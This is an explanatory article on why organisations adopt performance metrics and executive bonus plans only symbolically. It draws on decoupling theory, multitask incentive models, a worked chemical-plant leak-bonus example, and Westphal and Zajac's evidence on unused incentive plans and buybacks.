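# When new performance metrics and bonuses change an organisation, and when they are only for show

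## What does it mean to adopt a metric or a bonus only in form?

A performance metric is a number or rating by which an organisation judges performance, such as profit, the share of trains that run on time, or the number of injuries in a year. Companies, hospitals and public agencies introduce new metrics all the time and often attach bonuses to them, expecting people to work differently. Sometimes they do. In other cases, managers announce the metric but make decisions as before, the board pays the bonus every year regardless of the result, or staff reach the target without fixing the problem it was meant to address.

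An organisation adopts a metric or pay plan symbolically when it announces the plan but neither uses it in decisions nor changes how it works. Adoption is substantive when decisions, money and ways of working change along with the plan. Organisation theorists use "decoupling" for a lasting gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does or achieves. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) traces the idea to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who in 1977 described organisations that adopt the structures society expects of them but keep their actual work separate from those structures.

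### How a metric enters pay

An executive's pay in a large company usually has several parts. Base salary is fixed. The annual bonus, or annual incentive plan, depends on one year's results. A long-term incentive plan depends on results over several years and usually pays in shares or share units. Time-vested equity consists of shares or options that the executive earns by staying in the job, whatever the results, so a new metric in the bonus does not affect it.

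Most large American companies calculate the annual bonus by formula. The board sets a target bonus, often as a percentage of salary, and divides it among several metrics. The weight of a metric is its share of the bonus. The payout on a metric is what the company actually pays on it, as a percentage of the target amount. With weights w and payouts p, the calculation is:

bonus = salary × target percentage × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …)

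The *2025 Top 250 Annual Incentive Plan Report* (2025), by the pay consultancy FW Cook, examined the plans of the 250 largest companies in the S&P 500, mostly as they stood in 2024. It found that 93% of the plans used a formula, up from 83% six years earlier. For each metric, a company typically sets a threshold, below which it pays nothing, a target, and a maximum, above which the payout stops rising. At the median company, the profit threshold was 10% below the target and the maximum was 9% above it. The most common maximum payout was 200% of the target bonus. For 2024, the median chief executive received 120% of the target bonus, and the chief executive at the 25th percentile received 96%. An observer can therefore learn little from a single payout near 100%, because executives get roughly that in an ordinary year.

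A metric's weight matters more than its presence in a bonus plan. In the formula plans FW Cook studied, non-financial metrics together carried an average weight of 17%. At that weighting, a chief executive who exactly met the financial targets but scored zero on every non-financial metric would still collect 83% of the target bonus. Some utilities, energy and property companies give non-financial metrics a weight of 40% or 50%. A company can also use a metric as a modifier, which has no weight of its own but scales the calculated bonus up or down. Some modifiers can change the bonus by no more than 10%, while others can cancel it.

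Boards keep some discretion over the final payout. Under staff guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appears in PwC's *Section 119 Item 402(c)*, an amount counts as incentive pay only if the outcome was substantially uncertain when the company set the target and told the executives about it. If the board pays less than the formula produces, which is called negative discretion, the company still reports the reduced amount as incentive pay. If the board pays more, the excess belongs in a separate "Bonus" column, according to the law firm Cooley's *SEC posts new FAQs on new executive compensation rules*. Many plans also contain a clawback, which is a right to take back pay already awarded if there is misconduct, failure or misstatement.

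Outsiders know this much because US public companies must publish it. The SEC's investor glossary, under *Executive Compensation*, describes a table of total pay over three years for the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other best-paid executives. According to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Extensive Changes to Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements*, the SEC proposed on 13 November 2026 to limit the disclosure to the chief executive and chief financial officer and to cut the required topics of the accompanying discussion from seven to three. The tables would then often omit the chief operating officer, who may be responsible for safety at every plant. The proposal is not in force, and if the SEC adopts it in 2027, most companies would first apply it in documents they prepare in 2029.

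### What a routine is, and when it has changed

Pay tables show what people are paid, but not whether their work has changed. To judge that, researchers look at routines, which are repeated patterns of work that several people carry out together, such as hiring someone, setting a price, approving a release or reporting a fault.

Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, distinguished two aspects of every routine. The ostensive aspect is the routine in principle, the general idea people have in mind when they talk about "how we hire". The performative aspect is the routine in practice, or what particular people did at a particular time and place, such as filling a vacancy last March. A routine needs the general idea so that people can recognise and repeat the pattern, and it needs the performances for anything to happen.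 Feldman now prefers the verbs "patterning" and "performing", to stress that people create the pattern by acting, but the older terms are enough for judging a bonus.

In *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, Feldman, Pentland and colleagues write that researchers persistently mistake the written procedure for the routine itself. They recall a study by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman of office workers filing papers in triplicate, a task with seven defined steps. In practice the workers had to improvise, and part of their skill was making the finished file look as if they had followed the steps in order. Records can therefore be complete even when the work was done quite differently. Pentland and Feldman (2008) drew a similar lesson from a failed software project in *Designing routines*, whose subtitle refers to the folly of designing artifacts "while hoping for patterns of action". A bonus plan is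 also an artifact in this sense, since a board can write one in an afternoon without ensuring that anyone will work differently.

A core routine is one on which the organisation's main work or the goal of the metric depends. It has changed when its pattern shifts, so that different people take part in the decision, the steps come in another order, or the same finding leads to a different action. The new pattern must recur, including on days when no senior manager is watching, because individual performances of a routine vary anyway. Feldman and colleagues note that even buying stamps or serving fast food involves a good deal of variety. In time, the people involved also describe the new pattern as the normal way of doing the job. A new form, dashboard or committee may help to bring about such a change, but its existence is not evidence that the change has happened.

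### The four links between a plan and its goal

For a metric in a pay plan to do what its designers intend, four things have to hold:

1. Announcement: the organisation formally adopts the plan and tells people what the metric, the target and the weight are.
2. Scoring: someone measures the result, and money moves with it.
3. Work: people change the routines on which the result depends.
4. Goal: the changed work serves the purpose for which the organisation chose the metric.

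Policy–practice decoupling means that the policy exists but people do not carry it out. The chain breaks either at scoring or at work. It broke at work in Swedish Rail, a case Boxenbaum and Jonsson report from an earlier study. Management carried through a radical reform on paper and expected near chaos, but was surprised to find that the trains and the operational supervisors went on almost as before. The operating departments had cooperated willingly as long as the reform did not affect their work.

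In means–ends decoupling, people carry out a policy but it does not serve its stated goal. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished this from policy–practice decoupling, in which the policy is not carried out, and argued that means–ends decoupling has become more common and more consequential. It is also harder to see, because an outsider who checks only whether a company has implemented its plan will find that it has. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) therefore calls on corporate responsibility researchers to shift their focus from what companies implement to what those activities achieve.

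The links are in the order the plan intends, but events may happen in a different order. A crew may respond to a published count before any bonus is paid. The goal may also improve for reasons unrelated to the plan, so a good result does not prove that the middle links worked.

### A leak-prevention bonus at a chemical plant

Suppose a company runs a chemical plant and wants fewer leaks because a large one could poison people nearby. The plant manager has a salary of $200,000 and a target bonus of 20% of that, or $40,000. The board bases 45% of the bonus on production, 40% on profit and 15% on a new leak metric, so meeting the leak target is worth $6,000. The plant had 12 leaks last year, and the board sets the target at 10. The payout varies linearly between fixed points.

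| Leaks in the year | Payout on the metric | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | 0% | $0 |
| 14 (threshold) | 50% | $3,000 |
| 10 (target) | 100% | $6,000 |
| 8 | 150% | $9,000 |
| 6 or fewer (maximum) | 200% | $12,000 |

In outline, the routine that matters starts when an operator on a round notices a slowly leaking joint and hangs a tag on it. A planner ranks the tag against other jobs, a supervisor decides whether to stop the unit, and a maintenance crew replaces the gasket. If all four links hold, the manager's bonus rises and falls with the count, tags on dangerous joints move ahead of other jobs, supervisors stop units they would once have left running, and the risk of a serious release goes down.

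Suppose a company declares its commitment to leak prevention in its annual report, but the board never amends the bonus plan. Anyone who reads the plan will find no definition of a leak, no target and no weight, and the manager will receive the same bonus letter as last year.

If scoring fails, the metric is in the plan but doesn't affect the payout. For example, the plant might have 7, 12 and 19 leaks over three years, for which the formula would pay 175%, 75% and nothing. The board pays 100% each time, either citing "overall progress" or because nobody counted the leaks and the committee has no other figures to use. An observer needs several years of figures to notice, since a single 100% payout looks unremarkable.

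Suppose next that the company counts leaks honestly and pays bonuses according to the table, but the work stays the same. According to the maintenance log, a tagged joint still waits 40 days for repair, and the same people settle the same arguments in the same way. One year the count falls to 8 because weak demand left the plant half idle, and the manager collects an extra $3,000. The bonus weights may explain why nobody acted. Replacing the worst pump seals would mean stopping a unit for a week. If that pushed production from its target down to a threshold with a 50% payout, the manager would lose $9,000 on production to gain $3,000 for two fewer leaks.

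Gaming means improving the measured number without improving what it is meant to measure. It is an awkward case because it does change a routine. For example, operators might start to log small leaks as "drips", which do not count. They have changed how they record leaks, but the joints leak as before. An observer would see the official count fall while gasket use, gas-detector alarms and complaints from neighbours held steady.

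The last possibility is that everyone follows the plan in good faith but it doesn't achieve its goal. Crews now repair tagged joints within two days, the count drops to 5 and the manager earns the full $12,000. But the metric counts each leak as one, whether it releases a cupful or a tonne. The crews spend their hours on small joints that are easy to reach, and the inspection of a corroding storage tank is delayed by a year. The chance of a disaster is no lower than before, and perhaps higher. The observer couldn't learn this from the payout or the leak count and would have to check something outside the plan, such as the thickness of the tank wall or the list of overdue inspections.

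### A matter of degree, and often without intent

Real organisations seldom implement a metric or bonus either fully or not at all. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, compared 17 multinational corporations that had all adopted policies on social responsibility. They used ratings, documents, 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaign groups and regulators. They graded seven firms high on implementation, five low to medium and five low. Their method also allowed a firm to belong partly to a category, at one third or two thirds. The chemical company could partly implement its bonus by changing the repair routine at two plants out of five, or by paying strictly by the formula but with a weight of 2%.

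The same study is the main reason not to treat every gap as deception. Where managers knew much more about their firm's practices than outsiders did, they responded deliberately, and some faked compliance, depending on what they thought was in the firm's interest. Where outsiders made conflicting demands and managers interpreted the situation differently, the gap emerged without anyone planning it. Units found their own solutions, and headquarters policy was applied unevenly. An executive at a chemicals multinational said, "We can't manage everything from the center." Gondo and Amis (2013), in *Variations in Practice Adoption*, go further and dispute that differences in adoption stem from conscious decisions at all. They distinguish accepting a practice from implementing it. Where the talk around a practice is already familiar and everyone agrees with it, people may not notice that nobody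 is doing it.

Some theorists would reserve the word decoupling for deliberate cases. Meyer and Rowan meant a conscious separation, and Boxenbaum and Jonsson warn against confusing it with "loose coupling", the ordinary slackness between the parts of any organisation. They also leave open whether an organisation is decoupling if its members sincerely believe they are carrying out the policy and outsiders disagree. The motive makes little difference to the danger for people living near the chemical plant, but it matters more when choosing a remedy. Managers who are struggling to carry out the policy may welcome a clearer definition of a leak and a larger maintenance crew, whereas managers who are faking compliance have a reason to keep inspectors away from the maintenance log.

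## Why would an organisation adopt a measure and not act on it?

Adopting a metric takes work even if nobody uses it, because someone has to draft the plan and the board has to approve it. If outsiders find out that nobody used it, the company may look worse than if it had promised nothing. Researchers give several explanations for why organisations still adopt measures they don't act on. They disagree about who benefits and whether anyone intends it, and some economists argue that a weak bonus is not a fault.

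### Looking proper while getting the work done

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so much formal structure, such as departments, plans and procedures, if it doesn't control the work. Researchers who studied real organisations kept finding that people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and inspected the work too vaguely to coordinate it much. These findings conflicted with the usual theory that organisations have formal structure because it coordinates work efficiently.

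Meyer and Rowan argue that much of an organisation's structure comes from outside. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a responsible organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They call these prescriptions "myths". A myth in this sense may well be useful, but people assume it is without checking its effect on results. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, and with it loans, funding and protection from blame. In one of their examples, a company without safety rules and a safety department risks being accused of negligence, and a No Smoking sign helps protect it from that accusation whether or not anyone enforces the rule. An economic forecast that nobody reads can also protect managers whose plan fails, because it shows that they followed a prudent procedure.

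These outside rules cause problems when an organisation applies them to its work. They are general, so a mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit a particular group of pupils. Conforming also costs money without increasing output. A university that hires a Nobel laureate gains prestige but gets less teaching for each dollar it spends. The rules also often contradict each other because they come from different sources.

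Meyer and Rowan consider four ways out and find a flaw in each:

- The organisation can refuse to conform, but then it loses support, and it may not be able to prove that it is efficient.
- It can conform rigidly and cut itself off from the outside world, but it still has to deal with suppliers and clients, and people soon see that the rules don't work.
- It can admit that its structure doesn't fit its work, which destroys the legitimacy it was after.
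- It can promise reform, which concedes that the present structure is wrong.

The remaining option is decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure but letting the work proceed independently of it. This lasts only if nobody looks too closely, since a serious inspection would document the inconsistencies. Organisations therefore state their goals vaguely, leave the work to professionals whom managers don't closely supervise, and avoid collecting figures on results. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, try to ignore their cure rates. Staff settle practical problems informally, and everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because that is easier and more predictable than checking.

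This explanation doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence people show in such an organisation is not fraudulent, and that committed staff work hard out of public view to make sure the work gets done. They don't say whether the arrangement is good for society. At the chemical plant, the company would add a leak metric because insurers, regulators and investors expect one. Supervisors would still use their judgement to decide when to stop a unit, and nobody would compare the leak count with the maintenance log.

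The theory also implies where the gap should be widest, namely where outsiders can't easily judge the product. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to discredit a high-school graduate. Meyer and Rowan put schools, research units and government bureaucracies among the organisations whose output is difficult to appraise. (Means–ends decoupling is also likely in such opaque fields, as Boxenbaum and Jonsson report.)

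Later research supports parts of this. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, studies have found more decoupling where organisations face strong coercion to adopt a practice, and where they distrust whoever is pressing them. One study concluded that the firms that did not carry out a structural change proclaimed it most fervently. Companies with close ties to government are more reluctant to decouple if those ties mean officials may be watching. But researchers have barely studied what happens to a whole field when many of its members decouple. Meyer and Rowan's argument also does little to explain why one company decouples while a competitor under the same expectations does not.

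### Conceding the form of a reform

A political explanation is based on managers' influence over their own pay. Shareholders own a company but managers run it, and their interests can differ. Economists call this the agency problem, and performance pay is a standard remedy. The legal scholars Bebchuk and Fried argue that performance pay can also be part of the problem, because managers can use their influence to extract more than an efficient contract would give them.

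Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, describe why a company might adopt an incentive plan and barely use it. Other things being equal, chief executives prefer pay that depends little on performance, because uncertain pay is worth less to someone who dislikes risk. They also want to keep their freedom from the board. In the 1980s pension funds and other large investors demanded pay that depended on results, and refusing them openly was awkward. A company could instead adopt a long-term incentive plan, justify it as serving shareholders' interests, and then award nothing or only trivial amounts under it. This would appear to meet the investors' demand while exposing the chief executive to hardly any extra risk.

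In Meyer and Rowan's theory, outsiders are partners in the arrangement and prefer not to check whether the organisation acts on what it adopts, and the organisation as a whole becomes more likely to survive. In Westphal and Zajac's account, investors see the announcement but can't tell whether the company will use the plan, and they react partly to how they expect other investors to react. The manager benefits at the owners' expense.

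If the political explanation is right, empty plans should be most common where the chief executive dominates the board. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, did find them especially prevalent in firms with powerful chief executives. An empty plan should also make other reforms less likely, because investors who believe that pay has solved the agency problem have less reason to demand a separate board chair or more outside directors. Those changes are harder to fake, since a company can't have a separate chair without appointing one. Westphal and Zajac found evidence of this deterrent effect in data from more than 400 companies. Meyer and Rowan's theory gives no reason to expect it, because a company seeking legitimacy might just as well adopt every reform that investors admire.

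The political explanation works best when one person has a clear interest and the power to act on it, as with a chief executive's own pay. It explains less about a repair metric for maintenance crews, where none of the chief executive's money is at stake. Crilly and colleagues object that large firms have many managers, whose perceptions and interests differ and who don't always act together.

### Faking and muddling through in 17 companies

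To find out why firms under the same pressure respond differently, Crilly and colleagues put their 17 multinationals into pairs and groups of three. The companies in each group were in the same industry and similar in size and international reach, but at least one carried out its social responsibility policy much more thoroughly than the others. The researchers then looked at four conditions, two outside the firm and two inside it:

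- **Room to hide.** Campaigners, regulators and other outsiders scored companies from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared the scores with those of a rating agency that had better data. Outsiders were too generous to banks and food companies. They were much better informed about chemical companies, whose emissions data are public.
- **Agreement among outsiders.** Interviewees said what they thought companies in the industry were responsible for, from obeying the law to solving social problems. Their answers varied least in mining and energy and most in technology, banking and food.
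- **The firm's interest.** Executives divided ten points among four reasons for social responsibility. Two were about avoiding risk and cost, and two were about sales and new opportunities.
- **Agreement among managers.** Executives answered the same question about responsibility as the outsiders, and the researchers measured how far they differed.

The method, fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, looks for combinations of conditions shared by firms with the same outcome, rather than estimating the average effect of each condition.

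Two combinations of conditions were associated with decoupling. In the first, which the study calls evasive, the firm could avoid scrutiny, its executives saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk and cost, and they disagreed about what it required. A food company, a mining company and an energy company fitted this pattern, and all three placed their responsibility unit in communications or corporate relations. An outsider described the mining company's good works as "just a lot of blah-blah". Its compliance executive wanted colleagues to take safety more seriously but said such concerns were "out of scope" because only the financial result counted.

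The other combination, emergent decoupling, occurred where outsiders wanted different things and managers disagreed among themselves, even though the firm could hide little from outsiders. Two technology companies and a chemical company fitted this pattern. At one technology company, a regional head dropped a project with an education ministry, citing a lack of local acceptance. An environmental campaigner who had visited the other technology company's factories in China thought its headquarters didn't know enough about conditions there. The executive responsible for the chemical company's policy wanted one standard everywhere, but the business units had substantial autonomy.

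The most telling comparison is between the two food companies, called Edible and Consumption in the study. Both could have hidden a failure to act, and executives at both disagreed about what responsibility meant. Consumption had won awards for its reputation, though one of its managers said its internal behaviour needed to change. Edible built its policy into purchasing, product development and hiring because its executives expected to gain from it, for example by securing supplies and attracting staff. It also had a reason to be open, because outsiders distrust all companies when they can't tell good ones from bad. A company that wants to work closely with suppliers and campaign groups therefore has to let them see how it operates.

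Shared beliefs, as well as self-interest, led companies to act on their policies. At a bank, a technology company and a chemical company, managers carried out the policies because they agreed on what the company owed society. In some cases they had agreed long before anyone wrote it down.

Linking pay to social goals did not consistently go with acting on them. Edible tied almost none of its managers' bonuses to social goals and still acted on them. The evasive energy company linked some salaries to social performance, while its better-performing competitor linked most employees' salaries to it. These are only examples from a few firms, but they are reason enough not to judge a firm's commitment by its pay links alone.

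The two combinations account for only somewhat more than half of the decoupling the study found (a coverage of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). One mining company fitted neither, because its executives agreed with one another. They shared a narrow view of their responsibilities and did little. The researchers chose companies for their differences in implementation, so the sample can't show how common faking is. And because they observed each firm over a short period, they can't establish that the conditions came first and caused the gap.

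### When a weak incentive is the best contract

Economists argue that a company might choose in good faith to offer a bonus too weak to change behaviour, or no bonus at all. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employees receive fixed wages even when their employers could measure and reward results.

The simplest case has one task. A manager chooses an amount of effort, e, and each unit is worth 1 to the company. The company can't see effort, only a result that equals effort plus luck. It pays a salary plus a bonus rate, β, for each unit of the result. Three other quantities matter:

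- c is how steeply the burden of effort rises. The total burden is ½ce².
- σ² is the variance of luck, or how much the result swings for reasons outside the manager's control.
- r is the manager's dislike of risk.

The manager works harder until the bonus for one more unit equals the burden of producing it, so β = ce, and effort is β/c. But the bonus also exposes the manager to luck. In this model that lowers the value of the pay by ½rβ²σ², which the company has to make up in salary. The joint gain to company and manager is therefore:

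e − ½ce² − ½rβ²σ²

Substituting β/c for e and choosing the β that makes the total largest gives:

β = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

If luck plays no part, the best rate is 1 and the manager receives the full value of each extra unit. When r and c both equal 1, the best rate is 0.8 for a fairly reliable metric with a variance of 0.25, but only 0.2 for a noisy one with a variance of 4. Daily tonnage might be a reliable metric, and a yearly count of rare toxic releases a noisy one. A board that ties little money to such a count may therefore have thought carefully about it.

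Most jobs involve more than one task, and here Holmstrom and Milgrom made their main contribution. They argued that a bonus also directs attention, so a reward for one task can draw effort away from another. A simple version of their model has effort on output, e₁, and effort on safety, e₂, with bonus rates β₁ and β₂. The burden of the work is:

½(e₁² + e₂²) + γe₁e₂

The symbol γ (gamma) stands for how far work on one task makes the other more burdensome. At zero the tasks don't interfere, and the closer γ is to 1, the more they compete for the same time and energy. The manager again works at each task until its bonus rate equals the burden of a little more effort:

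β₁ = e₁ + γe₂

β₂ = e₂ + γe₁

Solving the two equations for safety effort gives:

e₂ = (β₂ − γβ₁)/(1 − γ²), or zero if that is negative

Suppose γ is 0.5.

| Output rate β₁ | Safety rate β₂ | Output effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With an output rate of 1, a safety rate of 0.5 or less produces no safety effort. Even if the company scores the metric honestly and pays real money on it, the manager will work as before, collecting more in lucky years and less in unlucky ones. The chemical plant manager, who stood to lose $9,000 on production to gain $3,000 on leaks, was in this position. At a safety rate of 0.8, the manager starts to work on safety, but output effort falls from 1 to 0.8. To get the same safety effort with no loss of output, the board would have to raise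 the output rate to 1.2 and the safety rate to 0.9. That would cost more, because the manager would be working harder and bearing more risk.

As the last row of the table shows, an employer can also get safety effort by leaving the safety rate at 0.5 and cutting the output rate to 0.7. This matters most when nobody can measure the safety work, because the employer then can't pay a bonus for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work willingly, without a bonus, and on a fixed wage will divide it as the employer asks. Their example is a building contractor whose attention to detail is essential but unmeasurable, while anyone can see whether the job is finished on time. In their model, any bonus for finishing on time makes the contractor put no effort into detail, which makes the job worthless, so the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't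 mind risk. Critics of paying teachers by test scores similarly fear that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

The employer can also restrict what people do, or divide the jobs differently. In the model, the best division puts easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks in another with weak incentives. For example, a plant could pay its production manager by output and give a salaried inspector the authority to stop a unit.

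Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for the theory in existing research on other industries. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither is a test of a safety bonus.

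The argument is an incomplete defence of weak safety bonuses. It counts only the gains to the company and the manager, so harm to neighbours from a toxic release matters only if the company expects to pay for the damage. A contract can therefore be best for both parties and still leave the neighbours in danger. The argument also assumes that whoever designs the contract wants the largest joint gain, which conflicts with the political explanation. And although it can justify paying little or nothing for safety, it doesn't explain why a company would announce a long-term plan and then award nothing under it.

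### Telling the explanations apart

Any of these explanations could account for a small safety weight, so an observer learns more from how the company responds when circumstances change. Suppose new sensors make it cheap to count leaks accurately. If the weight was small because leak counts were noisy, the board is likely to raise it. If the metric was for appearances, as Meyer and Rowan describe, the company is likely to be slow to install the sensors or to keep their readings out of its evaluations. If executives were protecting their pay, the plants may well get the sensors while the bonus formula stays the same.

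If every plant's leaks were published, a company that was faking compliance and relied on outsiders' ignorance would probably have to act or drop its claims. A company that was muddling through might change very little, since the chemical company in Crilly and colleagues' emergent group, which was muddling through, already worked in an industry where outsiders could compare emissions. To change, such a company would need managers who agreed on what the policy required.

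A change of power at the top is a better test of the political explanation. If a dominant chief executive leaves and an independent chair takes over the board, the political explanation predicts that the company will start making awards under a dormant plan. Meyer and Rowan's theory does not predict this, because outside expectations and the practical demands of the work have not changed.

The political and economic explanations are the hardest to separate, because both begin with a manager who dislikes risk. A chief executive who wants little pay at stake can always argue that the safety metric is too noisy, and may be right. One check is how the board treats other noisy measures, such as share prices, which Westphal and Zajac note also move for reasons outside a manager's control. If a board pays heavily in shares but says that leak counts are too unpredictable to reward, noise can't be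 its whole reason. The owners may value a higher share price more than fewer leaks.

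## How often are executive pay plans adopted and never used?

About half of new plans went unused in the period that researchers have documented best, 1985 to 1991. Westphal and Zajac (1998) counted 197 new long-term incentive plans for chief executives in a sample of 408 large American companies. In 102 cases, or 52%, the company announced no award under the plan. The same two researchers produced most of the other evidence, from overlapping sets of large companies, so their studies don't confirm one another as independent ones would.

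### Separating the plan from the award

A long-term pay plan takes effect in two steps. First, the board adopts the plan and describes it in the proxy statement, the document a US company sends shareholders before its annual meeting. The plan allows the board to award performance shares or units, which turn into shares or cash after three to six years if the company meets its profit goals. Second, the board grants a specific number of these shares or units to the chief executive. If a plan sets aside 500,000 performance shares but the board grants none, the chief executive gets nothing from the plan, whatever happens to profits.

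Westphal and Zajac's 1994 study, which followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades, was the first to track the adoption and use of these plans separately on a large scale. A substantial number of companies adopted a plan and then made no grants, or only trivial ones. This was more common in companies with powerful chief executives and in those that had been performing poorly. The link with poor performance may be because investors press hardest for reform when results are bad, which is also when a chief executive has most to fear from pay that depends on results.

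Companies that adopted plans early were more likely to use them to bring the chief executive's interests closer to those of shareholders, while later adopters were more likely to want the legitimacy of having a plan, which investors by then expected of a large company.

For the 1998 study, the researchers read each company's proxy statements from before and after the adoption to check that the plan was new. They left out amendments to old plans and stand-alone awards of restricted stock, which pay out whatever the results. They called an adoption symbolic if the company announced no grant of any kind under the plan, and substantive if it announced one. The grants averaged 26% of the chief executive's total pay and ranged from 2% to 93%. A company that granted 2% counts as substantive even though its chief executive had almost nothing at stake, so in this respect the 52% underestimates how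 many adoptions were symbolic.

### The reasons companies gave

Companies often explained a new plan at length. Zajac and Westphal (1995), in *Accounting for the Explanations of CEO Compensation*, analysed the explanations in 15 years of proxy statements. More than 90% of the companies that gave a reason relied on one or both of two arguments. One was that the plan would help to keep scarce managerial talent, which companies favoured early in the period. The other was that it would tie the chief executive's pay to shareholders' wealth. The researchers call this the agency explanation. In 1988, for example, the aluminium company Alcoa told shareholders it would put "an increasing share of management's overall compensation at risk". (Westphal and Zajac quote Alcoa for its wording and don't report whether it used its plan.)

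Zajac and Westphal found no difference in actual incentives between companies that gave the agency explanation and those that didn't. In the 1998 data, companies gave an agency explanation for 53 of the 102 unused plans and 44 of the 95 used plans.

### How share prices responded

To find out whether investors rewarded unused plans, Westphal and Zajac ran an event study, which measures how a share price moves around an announcement. They used the day each company mailed its proxy statement as the event date. For each company they calculated the excess return, which is the actual return minus the return on a portfolio of shares with similar sensitivity to the market. If a company's shares rose 3% while the comparable portfolio rose 1%, the excess return was 2%. The last two columns of the table divide the unused plans by the explanation the company gave.

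| Period around the mailing date | Used plans (95) | Unused plans (102) | Unused, agency explanation (53) | Unused, no agency explanation (49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day before to the day itself | 1.85% | 2.13% | 2.83% | 1.37% |
| 5 days before to 5 days after | 2.12% | 1.79% | 2.44% | 1.16% |
| 5 days before to 25 days after | 0.86% | 1.15% | 2.04% | 0.79% |
| 5 days before to 385 days after | 1.59% | 1.96% | 2.53% | 0.91% |

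Share prices rose about as much when companies announced plans they never used as when they announced plans they did use. A rise of 2.13% in two days adds roughly $107 million to the value of a $5 billion company. The last two columns differ more than the first two, so the wording of the announcement seems to have mattered more than whether the chief executive received an award. A regression that controlled for the board's power, earlier stock options, institutional ownership and the year of adoption gave the same result. Professional investors were no more sceptical, since unused plans raised the share price whether institutions owned a lot of the company or little.

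Some of the averages don't match their parts: over 31 days, the figures for the two groups of unused plans imply an average of about 1.44%, but the table gives 1.15%. Many other events could also move the share price over the longest period, so the two-day figures are the most reliable. Proxy statements contain other news too, although earlier research on randomly chosen companies had found no general rise in share prices around the mailing date. Westphal and Zajac also cite a 1992 study by Gaver, Gaver and Battistel that detected no significant investor response to new performance plans, possibly because its sample included smaller companies.

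### Whether unused plans held off other reforms

To measure how much adopting a pay plan deterred other reforms, Westphal and Zajac compared companies that had adopted one in the previous three years with companies that had not. They looked at whether the companies appointed a separate board chair and whether they raised the ratio of outside to inside directors.

In their model, companies that had recently adopted a plan and not used it had about 56% lower odds of separating the two top jobs in a given year. That would reduce a 5% yearly chance to a little over 2%. The result for outside directors is similar but weaker. The ratio rose by an average of 0.03 a year across the sample, and by 0.022 less after an unused plan, an estimate that only just passes a one-tailed test of significance. Both effects were stronger when the company had given the agency explanation.

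Plans that companies did use had at least as large an effect on whether the jobs of chief executive and chair were separated. An innocent explanation for those companies is that boards that have given their chief executives strong incentives may need to supervise them less. This can't explain the result for unused plans, where no incentive had replaced supervision. However, a dominant chief executive might cause both outcomes, by leaving the plan unused and by refusing to give up the chair. The model accounts for the board's earlier strength only through indirect measures, such as how many directors joined after the chief executive, so it can't rule this out.

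### Buybacks that companies announced and didn't carry out

In a share buyback, a company spends cash on its own shares, which returns money to shareholders and leaves managers less to spend on acquisitions or perks. The board announces how many shares the company may buy but doesn't commit to a date. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), Westphal and Zajac compared announcements with purchases at 412 large US companies. These companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the five years before.

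This measure is finer than the one for incentive plans because it records how much of a plan a company carried out. In an average year with an open plan, companies bought 9% of the shares still available under it. Across ten years of earlier plans, they had left an average of 57% of the announced shares unbought.

Companies bought fewer of the available shares when the chief executive had more power over the board. The researchers measured power by how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how many shares the directors owned. The effect is small in the full model, where an increase in power of about one standard deviation went with buying 0.4 percentage points less of the available shares in a year, against an average of 9%. The simple correlation is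 stronger, at −0.22.

Companies also bought back fewer shares if they shared directors with companies that had left buybacks or incentive plans unused. The same was true of companies with an unused incentive plan of their own, especially those with a powerful chief executive. Westphal and Zajac conclude that companies learn from their own and others' experience that they can announce a policy without carrying it out. If so, an unused pay plan is a reason to look more closely at the company's other promises.

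Westphal and Zajac acknowledge that a company may leave a buyback unfinished for ordinary reasons, such as an unexpected research project, a price war or a lawsuit, but argue that these are unlikely to happen more often to companies with powerful chief executives. In Phys.org's *Some Stock Repurchase Plans Just Empty Promises* (2009), the finance professor David Ikenberry accepts that companies sometimes announce buybacks they never mean to pursue, but calls such plans rare. The two views are compatible because Ikenberry is talking about intent, while Westphal and Zajac count unbought shares whatever the reason. Few executives would admit the intent, since announcing a larger buyback than the company expects to make is illegal, as *Stock Repurchases and False Signals* points out.

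### What a missing grant proves

A company may also have innocent reasons for making no grants under a plan it has adopted. The board might want a plan ready for the next chief executive, or the company might have had a bad year after adopting it. The company may also have tied pay to results in another way. In the 1998 sample, stock options granted over the previous two years were worth an average of 25% of total pay, so a chief executive with an unused plan could still gain or lose a great deal as the share price moved.

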